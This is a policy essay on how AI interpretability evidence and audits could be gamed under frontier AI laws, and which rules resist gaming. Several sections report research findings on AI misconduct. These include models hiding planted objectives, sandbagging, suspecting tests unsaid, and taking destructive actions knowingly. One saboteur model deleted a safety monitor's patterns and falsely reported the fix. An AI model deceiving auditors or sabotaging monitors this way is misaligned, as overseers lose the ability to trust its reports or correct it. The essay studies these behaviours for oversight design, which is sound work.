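A study missing from an approval document may have been done later, but other evidence also suggests that checks on these devices are limited. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a team led by MIT researchers looked at 1,357 devices and found only three that had been tested for whether they improve patients' health. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* studied reports of harm and malfunction for about 950 devices and judged the FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety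 and effectiveness.

These reviews suggest that a regulator can't assume later checks will catch problems that an explanation didn't reveal. They don't show that explanations crowded out monitoring, because they didn't compare devices with and without explanations.

### What counts can reveal about motive

A count like 18 audits from 391 employers could result from employers hiding bad results, lawyers reading a vague definition narrowly, or companies not using these tools at all, so it doesn't prove bad intentions. The fines and lawsuits show that employers would sometimes benefit from hiding bad results, but not how many did. The FDA figures have the same weakness, since a manufacturer may skip a study because it fears the results or because nobody asked for one.

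Auditors' private files would be much better evidence. If the audits employers withheld had far lower impact ratios than the ones they published, an innocent explanation for withholding them would be hard to believe.

Researchers could also look for bunching just above 0.8. If a large collection of audits had 40 ratios between 0.80 and 0.82 but only ten between 0.78 and 0.80, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and somebody was probably aiming for the threshold. But an employer could have reached it by choosing convenient data or by making its tool fairer. The ratios would look the same either way, so researchers would have to check how the tool treats real applicants to know which had happened.

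Regulators need to know the motive because the right response depends on it. Higher fines might persuade an employer that is hiding a bad audit to publish it, but they would have little effect on one that sincerely believes the law doesn't cover its software. For that employer, the city would have to change the law's definition of the software it covers.

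## What frontier AI rules and company reports ask for now

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but none of their main provisions requires interpretability work. Frontier developers therefore have no legal interpretability requirement to game yet. At least one, Anthropic, publishes interpretability findings anyway, and some policy groups want governments to start rewarding the practice.

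### Laws that let developers choose their evidence

The three American laws share most of their wording. They cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators and responding to safety incidents, but not interpretability. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths. It can include them in a system card, the long report that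 developers often publish with a new model.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". So a developer could rely entirely on tests of its model's behavior, or add evidence from inside the network.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The report adds that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave society exposed to serious risks. The risk of acting too early is a good reason to keep particular interpretability methods out of a statute, but leaving them out makes checking harder because every company can offer a different kind of evidence.

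New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new state office will be able to write rules under it, so more specific requirements could follow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics as California's law but requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for not following their own frameworks.

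That last rule could discourage companies from committing to interpretability. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to search every new model for features linked to deception, while another promises only behavioral tests. If both skip the search to meet a deadline, only the first has broken its framework. Its lawyers may well prefer to write that it uses a range of methods, which may include interpretability.

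Illinois passed the third law. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two. The audits start in 2028, according to a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other.

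These are useful protections, and New York City's bias audits show why they might be needed. But the Illinois auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. If a developer promises an interpretability analysis in its framework, an auditor could confirm that someone ran it without checking whether it would have given the same result on a random network. The law doesn't require anyone to check this, but an auditor with technical expertise could still do so, so box-ticking isn't inevitable.

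### Europe's open-ended standard

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI were due to start on August 2, 2026.

The code addresses interpretability more directly than the American laws do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk. Its examples of emerging safety measures include transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators can use this reasoning to support their results if it faithfully represents the model's "inner workings". But the chapter's examples of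 ways to evaluate a model, such as question sets, adversarial testing and simulations, don't include interpretability.

The code requires companies that sign it to use evaluations that are at least "state-of-theart", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond current best practice. If researchers showed that an internal test reliably caught deception that behavioral tests missed, companies might have to adopt it without a change to the code. The code is therefore less likely than a list of named methods to keep companies using the same tools as research advances. But it gives much less guidance when experts disagree about which methods work, as they do about sparse autoencoders.

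### Why Anthropic opposed a mandate

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was too early to require interpretability tests. He hopes for a checkup, like an MRI scan for AI, that would probably detect a model's tendency to lie or seek power. But such testing was so undeveloped, he wrote, that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

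His own figures support this. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put coverage at about 3% at best. A mandatory scan could easily have passed a model whose dangerous features were among the other 97%.

Amodei wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. With no pass mark, a developer would have less reason to inflate a score. But it would still compete for a reputation, and most readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic hoped to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, so this kind of disclosure would probably help his company's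 reputation more than its rivals'.

American legislators adopted the general idea of disclosure but left out the part about interpretability, so no developer has to say whether it studies its models' internals.

Anthropic said in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months". AI companies naturally prefer flexible rules, but the results on sparse autoencoders suggest that the concern is real.

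By June 2026, Anthropic wanted much stronger regulation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer enough and proposes that developers publish regular risk reports, that at least one independent evaluator review them, and that governments be able to block or deter dangerous releases. The company's summary of this proposal doesn't mention interpretability.

Interpretability evidence could become a target under such a system even if no rule mentioned it. Suppose a model behaves badly in a safety test and the government is considering blocking it. The developer might offer an internal analysis showing that the model had recognized the test and was only playing along. If that argument can save a product worth billions of dollars, the developer has a strong reason to find an analysis that supports it.

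### The case for rewarding interpretability

The main argument for demanding evidence from inside a model is that a deceptive model could behave well in tests. Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they respond, but you wouldn't rely on the answer. As models get better at recognizing tests, good behavior becomes weaker evidence, and running more tests may not help.

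The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites forecasts that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027, while companies might need five to ten years to understand their models' internals reliably. If governments wait for mature methods before they reward interpretability, the methods may arrive too late. Companies may also invest too little on their own, since research that makes all AI safer doesn't necessarily bring quick profits.

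The memo proposes prizes, tax credits and research agreements. It also recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work, perhaps by counting a poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests similar financial incentives and recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a standard format for companies to disclose what they know about their models' internals. Neither document proposes banning models that nobody understands.

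The effect of a purchasing preference depends largely on whether the buyer can tell real understanding from a good presentation. Suppose an agency adds 10% to the price of any system whose developer can't explain it. A bid of $100 million then counts as $110 million and loses to a rival's bid of $108 million. The losing bidder would have paid up to $10 million for evidence that removed the penalty. If real understanding costs $30 million and a convincing file costs $2 million, the bidder will buy the file.

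The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges part of this difficulty. Its preference would require ranking companies' interpretability efforts using standard metrics, which it calls "potentially premature". Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates how unreliable a label can be with an autoencoder feature that researchers labeled "word starts with the letter S", but which very often failed to activate on "short". The group therefore treats interpretability as one source of evidence among several.

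These concessions weaken the case for tax credits and purchasing preferences more than the case for disclosure or research grants. A tax credit requires the government to decide which companies understand their models well enough, while a disclosure rule can require companies to report what they tried and what they found, including methods that failed. Judging by the multitask model, a ranking looks riskiest.

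Critics of mechanistic interpretability would object to the investment itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that modern AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might take less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. An explanation that compressed is likely to leave out the rare cases where models are most dangerous.

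They also think the field's record is poor. In one 2020 study, maps that supposedly showed which parts of an image influenced a model's output hardly changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

This is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation of a frontier model, but a weaker one against expecting answers to narrow questions, such as whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Answering those doesn't require compressing the whole model into a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favor studying models' internals through representation engineering, which examines and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and which they have used themselves. A regulator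 who accepted their whole argument would still have to judge claims about a model's internals, but those claims would come from a different method.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's recent system cards show what one developer chooses to publish when no law requires interpretability evidence. Anthropic has promoted this research for years, so its cards are little evidence of what other developers would do.

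Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April 2026. An online guide summarizes the card's analyses of the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers looked for features that affected the model's behavior using gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

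The company also used these features during training, not just for its report. *Section 4b* describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model).

*Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, analysis of the model's internals found signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. This weakened the company's own evidence that the model behaves well. It also supports the argument for internal evidence, since someone who read only the model's written reasoning could have missed the suspicion.

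The 29% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the method makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of the transcripts in which the model really is suspicious. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, the true rate of suspicion is 32%, but if it does so in 20% of them, the true rate is only 15%. A null baseline would help. Researchers could run the same analysis on ordinary conversations that nobody would mistake for a test, or on a scrambled model, and see how much "suspicion" it found.

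Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them. The card also reports that the model didn't always voice its awareness of being evaluated.

That claim depends on the model being "aware" that it is breaking a rule. A feature associated with wrongdoing might activate for that reason, or just because the text is about deleting files. Researchers could test this by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the user has permitted the deletion. If the feature were equally active in both, it would be responding to deletion rather than to rule-breaking.

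An earlier report, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes a more direct test. Researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and examined its behavior, including in honeypots, which are scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. If a model behaves worse with these representations inhibited, its earlier good behavior was partly a response to being tested.

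Such an experiment needs a control, because interfering with a network can damage it. Suppose a model normally misbehaves in 2% of honeypots, but in 8% when researchers suppress its awareness of the test. If suppressing random features by the same amount raises the figure to 7%, most of the increase is unrelated to awareness. If the figure stays at 2%, the experiment is much more convincing evidence that awareness was reducing misbehavior.

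A reader can check how well a card explains its methods and whether it includes controls like these, but can't repeat the analyses, because they require access to the model's internal activity and Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights. By contrast, the Mythos 5 card's result from a benchmark run by another company, Gray Swan, doesn't depend on Anthropic's reading of the model's internals. An Illinois auditor might eventually see more than the public if they decided the internal analyses were necessary for the audit.

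A company that cared only about looking safe could have left out the 29% and the claim about transgressive actions, so their publication is some evidence that these cards are not only for show. But nobody was going to stop Anthropic from selling a model because of those findings. If governments could block a release because of an internal finding, developers might investigate less or keep some results private, as some New York employers have done with their bias audits.

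### Whether compliance takes researchers away from research

No frontier law has yet made interpretability researchers write evidence for a regulator, so studies can't directly measure how much time this would take from their research. General reporting duties could still take up some of their time, because the people who know enough to write the reports may be those who would otherwise be studying the models. California asks large developers for a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Companies that sign the European code must usually update the safety reports on their most capable models every six months.

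A change in research priorities isn't enough to show that regulation has pushed a company out of interpretability. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, one interpretability method. The announcement came about six months before California enacted SB 53, and the researchers gave a scientific reason. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

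Anthropic, meanwhile, kept investing in the method and used it to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. The two large developers saw similar evidence and made different choices, which is normal in a young field. A standard toolkit might prevent decisions like DeepMind's. Its researchers could drop a disappointing method without having to persuade a regulator that they still understood their models.

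To show whether a rule diverted effort into reporting, records of staff time before and after it would have to separate open-ended research, debugging of the company's own models, and work on documents for outsiders. The records should also cover computing budgets. AI systems can do some of the labeling and writing, so a team could spend fewer hours on reports while still using computing power that might have gone to experiments.

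Even good records could be hard to interpret. Suppose a team of 40 has 36 people on research and four on documentation. After a new rule, it grows to 60, with 45 on research and 15 on documentation. The share doing research has fallen from 90% to 75%, but nine more people are doing it. If the company hired those nine because of the rule, the rule increased research. But if it would have hired 20 more researchers without the rule, the rule left it with 11 fewer than it would have had.

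There are also too few frontier developers for a reliable statistical comparison. Internal records of why managers reassigned researchers would probably be more useful. A memo moving three researchers from circuit analysis to the annual audit would be much better evidence than a fall in published papers, which could equally mean that a method had failed or that the company had become more secretive.

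## Rules and tests that are harder to game

A regulator can test an audit by having one team train a flaw into a model and seeing whether a separate team of auditors finds it. Researchers call this an auditing game. The auditors don't know what the flaw is or, in some versions, whether there is one.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that grade an AI model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to keep this secret. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. The auditors had to find the objective behind such oddities, which was to please the reward models.

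Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model from outside. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with inside access found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, so the result can't show how much interpretability added.

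Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) improved on this by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic had developed its agents on the same game, which may have inflated their results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a later agent that used a natural language autoencoder to find the cause without seeing the training data.

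Winning such a game is harder to fake than a high explanation score because someone else knows the right answer before the auditors start. The auditors can't change that answer by choosing a different measure, and they get no credit for a plausible but wrong explanation of the model.

But this works only if the auditors can't guess the secret. The AuditBench game has 14 possible secrets and lets an auditor submit ten guesses. An auditor who had seen the list could name any ten without examining the model and be right 71% of the time, which is better than the agents in the study did with any set of tools. The researchers didn't show their agents the list, but it is now public, so a regulator would need new secrets for every test.

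### How later games turned out

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviors in four models, using different training methods, and trained all 56 models not to confess. The behaviors included flattering users and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write varied openings, which the model then continued as raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

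Interpretability made a big difference in some cases. When one model was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts using chat. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. Yet two of the tools that worked from outside the model succeeded in 15. These results may understate what the internal tools can do, since the agent often failed to use good evidence. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent never checked whether the model was cheating on programming tests.

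None of these figures includes false alarms. An auditor who calls every model dangerous will never miss a dangerous one, so a fair game needs harmless models too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them in a test at the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the five models in the main game were sandbagging, which means hiding what they could do. The other three were harmless, but the team that made them had given some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

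After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also set them off. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by labeling every model as sandbagging.

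Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of their five models had learned to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of these models deleted the patterns the monitor looked for and reported that the problem was fixed. A human researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours.

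But these saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and the automated auditor flagged only one of the three by itself. Anthropic also designed both the saboteurs and the audit. That is fine for research, but a company that had to pass such a test could plant flaws it knew it could find. A regulator should therefore have someone else plant them.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An audit's success at finding planted flaws may be weak evidence that it can find flaws that arise by accident in training. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit detects 80% of planted objectives and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the audit detects accidental objectives equally well, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%, but if it detects only 20% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

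There is good reason to expect a gap. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models, such as mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military. They trained each quirk in several ways, adjusting the training so that the models showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

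Whoever plants the flaw in a test model can make an auditing tool look good or bad without changing how the flawed model behaves. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways and not treating the result from any single model as meaningful. They also found that the best results usually required a version of the model without the flaw for comparison, which auditors of a real frontier model may not have.

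*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on flaws nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd behavior in models' answers to real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, a Google model gave the wrong range for a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers. The investigator traced the mistake to the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

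The researchers then showed a different AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Giving this model a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle didn't improve its predictions, although all three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted flaws.

Planted flaws may be easier to detect because they tend to involve something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural flaw is often already in the prompt, and the tools rarely connect it to the behavior. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

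This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve these tools based on their success in auditing games. The study covered only behaviors that someone could change by editing a prompt, so it doesn't show that the tools are useless for finding hidden objectives. It also left out methods that intervene inside the network, such as activation patching.

Performance on auditing tasks can still be a better target than performance on a tool's training objective. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these tools could catch problems such as a model silently making something up. The tools improved on every test early in training, but further training could make them worse at some of the auditing tasks. A developer who looked only at the training objective might not notice the decline.

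### Rules about evidence

Regulators can also make ordinary reports harder to game. Each requirement below addresses a different problem, but a determined developer could get around any of them.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the method in advance | Trying many methods and submitting the best result | Try them privately, then declare the winner |
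| Include a null baseline | Results that would look just as good on a random model | Choose a baseline that any method would beat |
| Report every result | Withholding bad results | Keep early experiments off the record |
| Let the evaluator choose the test | Tuning the model or method to a known test | Learn what the evaluator usually asks |
| Take the evaluator's pay out of the developer's hands | Lenient auditors winning more business | Offer the evaluator other work later |

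These requirements work best together. Suppose a developer privately tries 20 explanations and declares the best one in advance. In the earlier example with equal variances, that explanation would score 2.64 on average, half of it from luck. If an evaluator then tests it on new cases, the score falls to about 1.32, which is its real faithfulness. The evaluator doesn't need to know about the other 19. However, testing on new cases removes only errors that change from one set of cases to the next, so an explanation that scored well because of its polished wording will score well again.

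Test results can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In tests by Heap and colleagues, sparse autoencoders often scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones, but those on trained networks easily beat a more thoroughly scrambled control. A developer allowed to choose would prefer the easier comparison, so the evaluator should choose the baseline or require both.

Reporting every test doesn't help if the developer gives only average scores. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, two of the sabotaging models had average scores no worse than the harmless models, although individual transcripts contained clear sabotage and statements of intent. The human auditor caught them by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts. A regulator should ask for the worst cases as well as the averages.

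A ban on payments that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, isn't enough if the developer can hire a different auditor next year. The regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers. Konrad and colleagues also propose that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and publish their disagreements instead of averaging them. But assigning auditors requires enough good ones to choose from, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

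### The same claim under a weak rule and a strong one

Suppose a developer claims that its sparse autoencoder helps explain its model's behavior. A weak rule might require the developer to "describe the interpretability methods used and summarize the findings". Without saying anything false, the developer could then report that an AI analyst using the autoencoder correctly predicted the effect of 142 out of 200 changes to prompts, or 71%, and add three impressive examples.

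A strong rule would require the developer to:

- settle on the autoencoder and its settings before an outside evaluator chooses the analyst and 200 cases of natural behavior;
- report how accurate the analyst is with the autoencoder, with only the conversation, and with autoencoder output from an unrelated conversation;
- report the results for every other tool it tried on the same task;
- give the evaluator all the individual predictions.

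The developer might then have to report 71% accuracy with the autoencoder, 70% with only the conversation and 70% with the unrelated output. The tool's apparent benefit would be only two extra correct predictions, which could easily be luck. Results from Karvonen and colleagues suggest that current tools would perform disappointingly in a comparison like this.

The evaluator should choose the analyst, because a weak analyst can make bad explanations look useful. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behavior. On new cases, the explanations helped weak AI models predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A developer allowed to choose the analyst could pick a weak one and pass the test with explanations that would mislead a more capable analyst.

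Even the strong rule covers only claims that someone can check by changing the prompt. If a developer claims that its model has no hidden objective, the evaluator would need an auditing game, and the doubts about planted flaws would apply to that test.

### Using simpler models or testing decisions directly

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by asking for fewer explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that developers should use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or simple point systems. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent how the model works.

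Rudin also disputes the common belief that this means giving up accuracy, at least for data organized into meaningful categories, such as criminal records. Konrad and colleagues cite research on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, the tool did no better than a simple model using only two facts about each person.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin also proposes making companies that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are. A company could game either rule by building a poor simple model for comparison. If its black box is 85% accurate and a careful simple model would be 84.5% accurate, the company could build a careless one that is 80% accurate and say that it needs the black box. An independent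 team should therefore build the simple model. The regulator would also have to check its inputs, because a formula with three terms isn't interpretable if one of them is a score from another company's secret model.

This approach is most promising for lending, hiring and criminal justice. In lending, however, credit research by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess favored complex models with well-designed explanation tools. The approach offers little for frontier language models, because nobody knows how to build a readable model with similar abilities.

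Bordt and colleagues recommend direct testing, which works for any model an examiner can run and doesn't depend on the developer's choice of explanation. It can be cheap even for language models. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations each involved several edits to a prompt and cost about $1–2.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that tests can guarantee safety. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because physics connects the two. They argue that no comparable theory connects one AI answer to another. Suppose a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests, and every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, then tell a child how to build a bomb when the child asks without it.

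A regulator can learn something useful from testing a model without a theory of how it works, even though passing a test can't guarantee good behavior in every future case. If an examiner picks 3,000 real cases at random and finds no failures, the failure rate among such cases is very likely below 0.1%. That could be good enough for a lender, but a model with a million conversations a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily, which is too many. The result also doesn't cover new ways people start using the model.

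Direct tests fail if the model can recognize them. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, tried to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, it would have correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Examiners can make tests harder to recognize by using real cases. A credit model that sees only a few numbers about each applicant has little information that could reveal a test, but a capable language model may notice small signs that a situation is artificial.

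### Six conditions for using a model

Konrad and colleagues think interpretability should be one of four kinds of evidence, along with behavioral tests, independent review, and input from experts and the people affected. They compare an AI system to a surgeon. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability, and the power to take away a license, and they don't need a theory of how a surgeon's brain works.

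Verification Coverage is a proposed measure that applies to one use of a model, not to the model in general. It has six components, each scored 1 if it is "present and sufficiently documented" and 0 otherwise. The last column gives examples of how a company might satisfy a component only on paper.

| Component | What it covers | How a company might pass on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the actual use falls within the approved purpose | Define the purpose so broadly that almost anything counts |
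| Verifier strength | Whether someone can check the outputs | Appoint a reviewer who approves nearly everything |
| Monitoring maturity | Whether anyone would detect failures after release | Write a monitoring plan and barely follow it |
| Accountability clarity | Whether a named party is responsible | Name a manager who has no power over the system |
| Contestability | Whether people can get reasons and appeal | Set up an appeals process that rarely changes a decision |
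| Revocation readiness | Whether there are set conditions for withdrawing the system | Set the conditions so high that nothing will meet them |

The overall result is the lowest of the six scores. A hospital system with five 1s and a 0 for monitoring averages 0.83, but its overall result is 0, so it can't go into use. This rule stops a company from making up for missing monitoring with an excellent interpretability report. It also gives companies less reason to game the interpretability score, because even a perfect report wouldn't be enough for approval.

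Critics might say such a measure creates false precision. Konrad and colleagues reply that evaluators would always publish the six scores with any summary, and that a company can't raise the lowest score by improving the other five. They would add independent assessment, published disagreements among evaluators, and withdrawal of the system if a check fails.

This addresses the worry about averages but not the one about box-ticking, because six yes-or-no items are also a checklist. The phrase "sufficiently documented" encourages companies to produce documents, and exceeding the minimum doesn't raise a company's score. Similarly, judges often accepted American employers' grievance procedures and compliance offices without asking whether they worked.

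Konrad and colleagues suggest some measures that are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. They would record response times and outcomes for appeals, and how quickly someone acts after a threshold for revocation is crossed. Evaluators could go further and borrow from auditing games. They could submit 50 test appeals based on known errors and count how many the company corrects. Correcting only five would undermine a claim that the appeals process works.

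Regulators might also find the minimum rule too strict to keep. Konrad and colleagues roughly rate how well existing rules in five areas, from medicine to criminal justice, cover the six components. Every area gets a low rating on at least one component, so none would pass if a low rating counted as 0. Konrad and colleagues consider this useful for finding what needs fixing. But if the rule blocked popular products, regulators would be under pressure to accept weaker documents.

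A deceptive model is the hardest case for the proposal. Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence from inside the model may be necessary where it is the only reliable sign of deception, yet none of the proposal's six components specifically requires it. An evaluator would have to insist on it under the verifier strength component, and a developer could argue that behavioral tests are enough.

### Minimum standards, burden of proof and expiry dates

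A minimum standard mainly addresses concealment. Lambin and Raizonville suggested one for cases where audits might lead firms to make their algorithms more obscure. A minimum standard also gives companies less reason to pile up evidence than a ranking does, but they may do only what the standard requires.

A regulator could require developers to use sparse autoencoders, or it could require their audit teams to find at least seven of ten flaws planted by an outside group while wrongly reporting flaws in no more than one of ten harmless models. The second standard allows any method and is harder to meet with paperwork. But a team that finds 60% of flaws on average would find at least seven of ten about 38% of the time, so the regulator would need a larger test or a limit on retries.

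Putting the burden of proof on developers discourages concealment, but it also gives them more reason to produce convincing false explanations. The regulator can limit this by deciding in advance which tests count as proof and having someone other than the developer run them.

Even then, the burden of proof is only as reliable as the tests used to meet it. If the auditors' first verdicts in the study by Taylor and colleagues had decided which models could be deployed, they would have blocked three harmless models and approved one that was hiding its abilities. A strict burden makes sense for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but it would be hard to justify for low-risk products while the tests are wrong so often.

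Expiry dates deal with old methods that stay in use because nobody has to reconsider them. A regulator could approve an explanation method for three years, then renew the approval only if the method still beats a null baseline and the best simple alternative on new cases. If SR 11-7 had expired every three years, American bank regulators would have had to reconsider it four times before they replaced it in 2026. They might have renewed it each time, but critics would have had regular chances to object.

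Konrad and colleagues would withdraw a system when something goes wrong. That is quicker than waiting for an expiry date, but someone has to notice the problem, and a bad explanation method may never visibly fail. An expiry date forces a review even if nobody has complained.

Renewal could become a formality too, especially if the companies that use a method also supply the evidence for keeping it. Very short limits would make researchers spend more time on renewals and make it harder for regulators to compare results from year to year. Nobody seems to have tried expiry dates for interpretability methods, so the right length is a guess. Three years may be too long for tools that read a language model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in February 2026 that activation oracles could help find some planted behaviors, and by August Karvonen and colleagues had found that the oracles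 didn't help predict natural ones.
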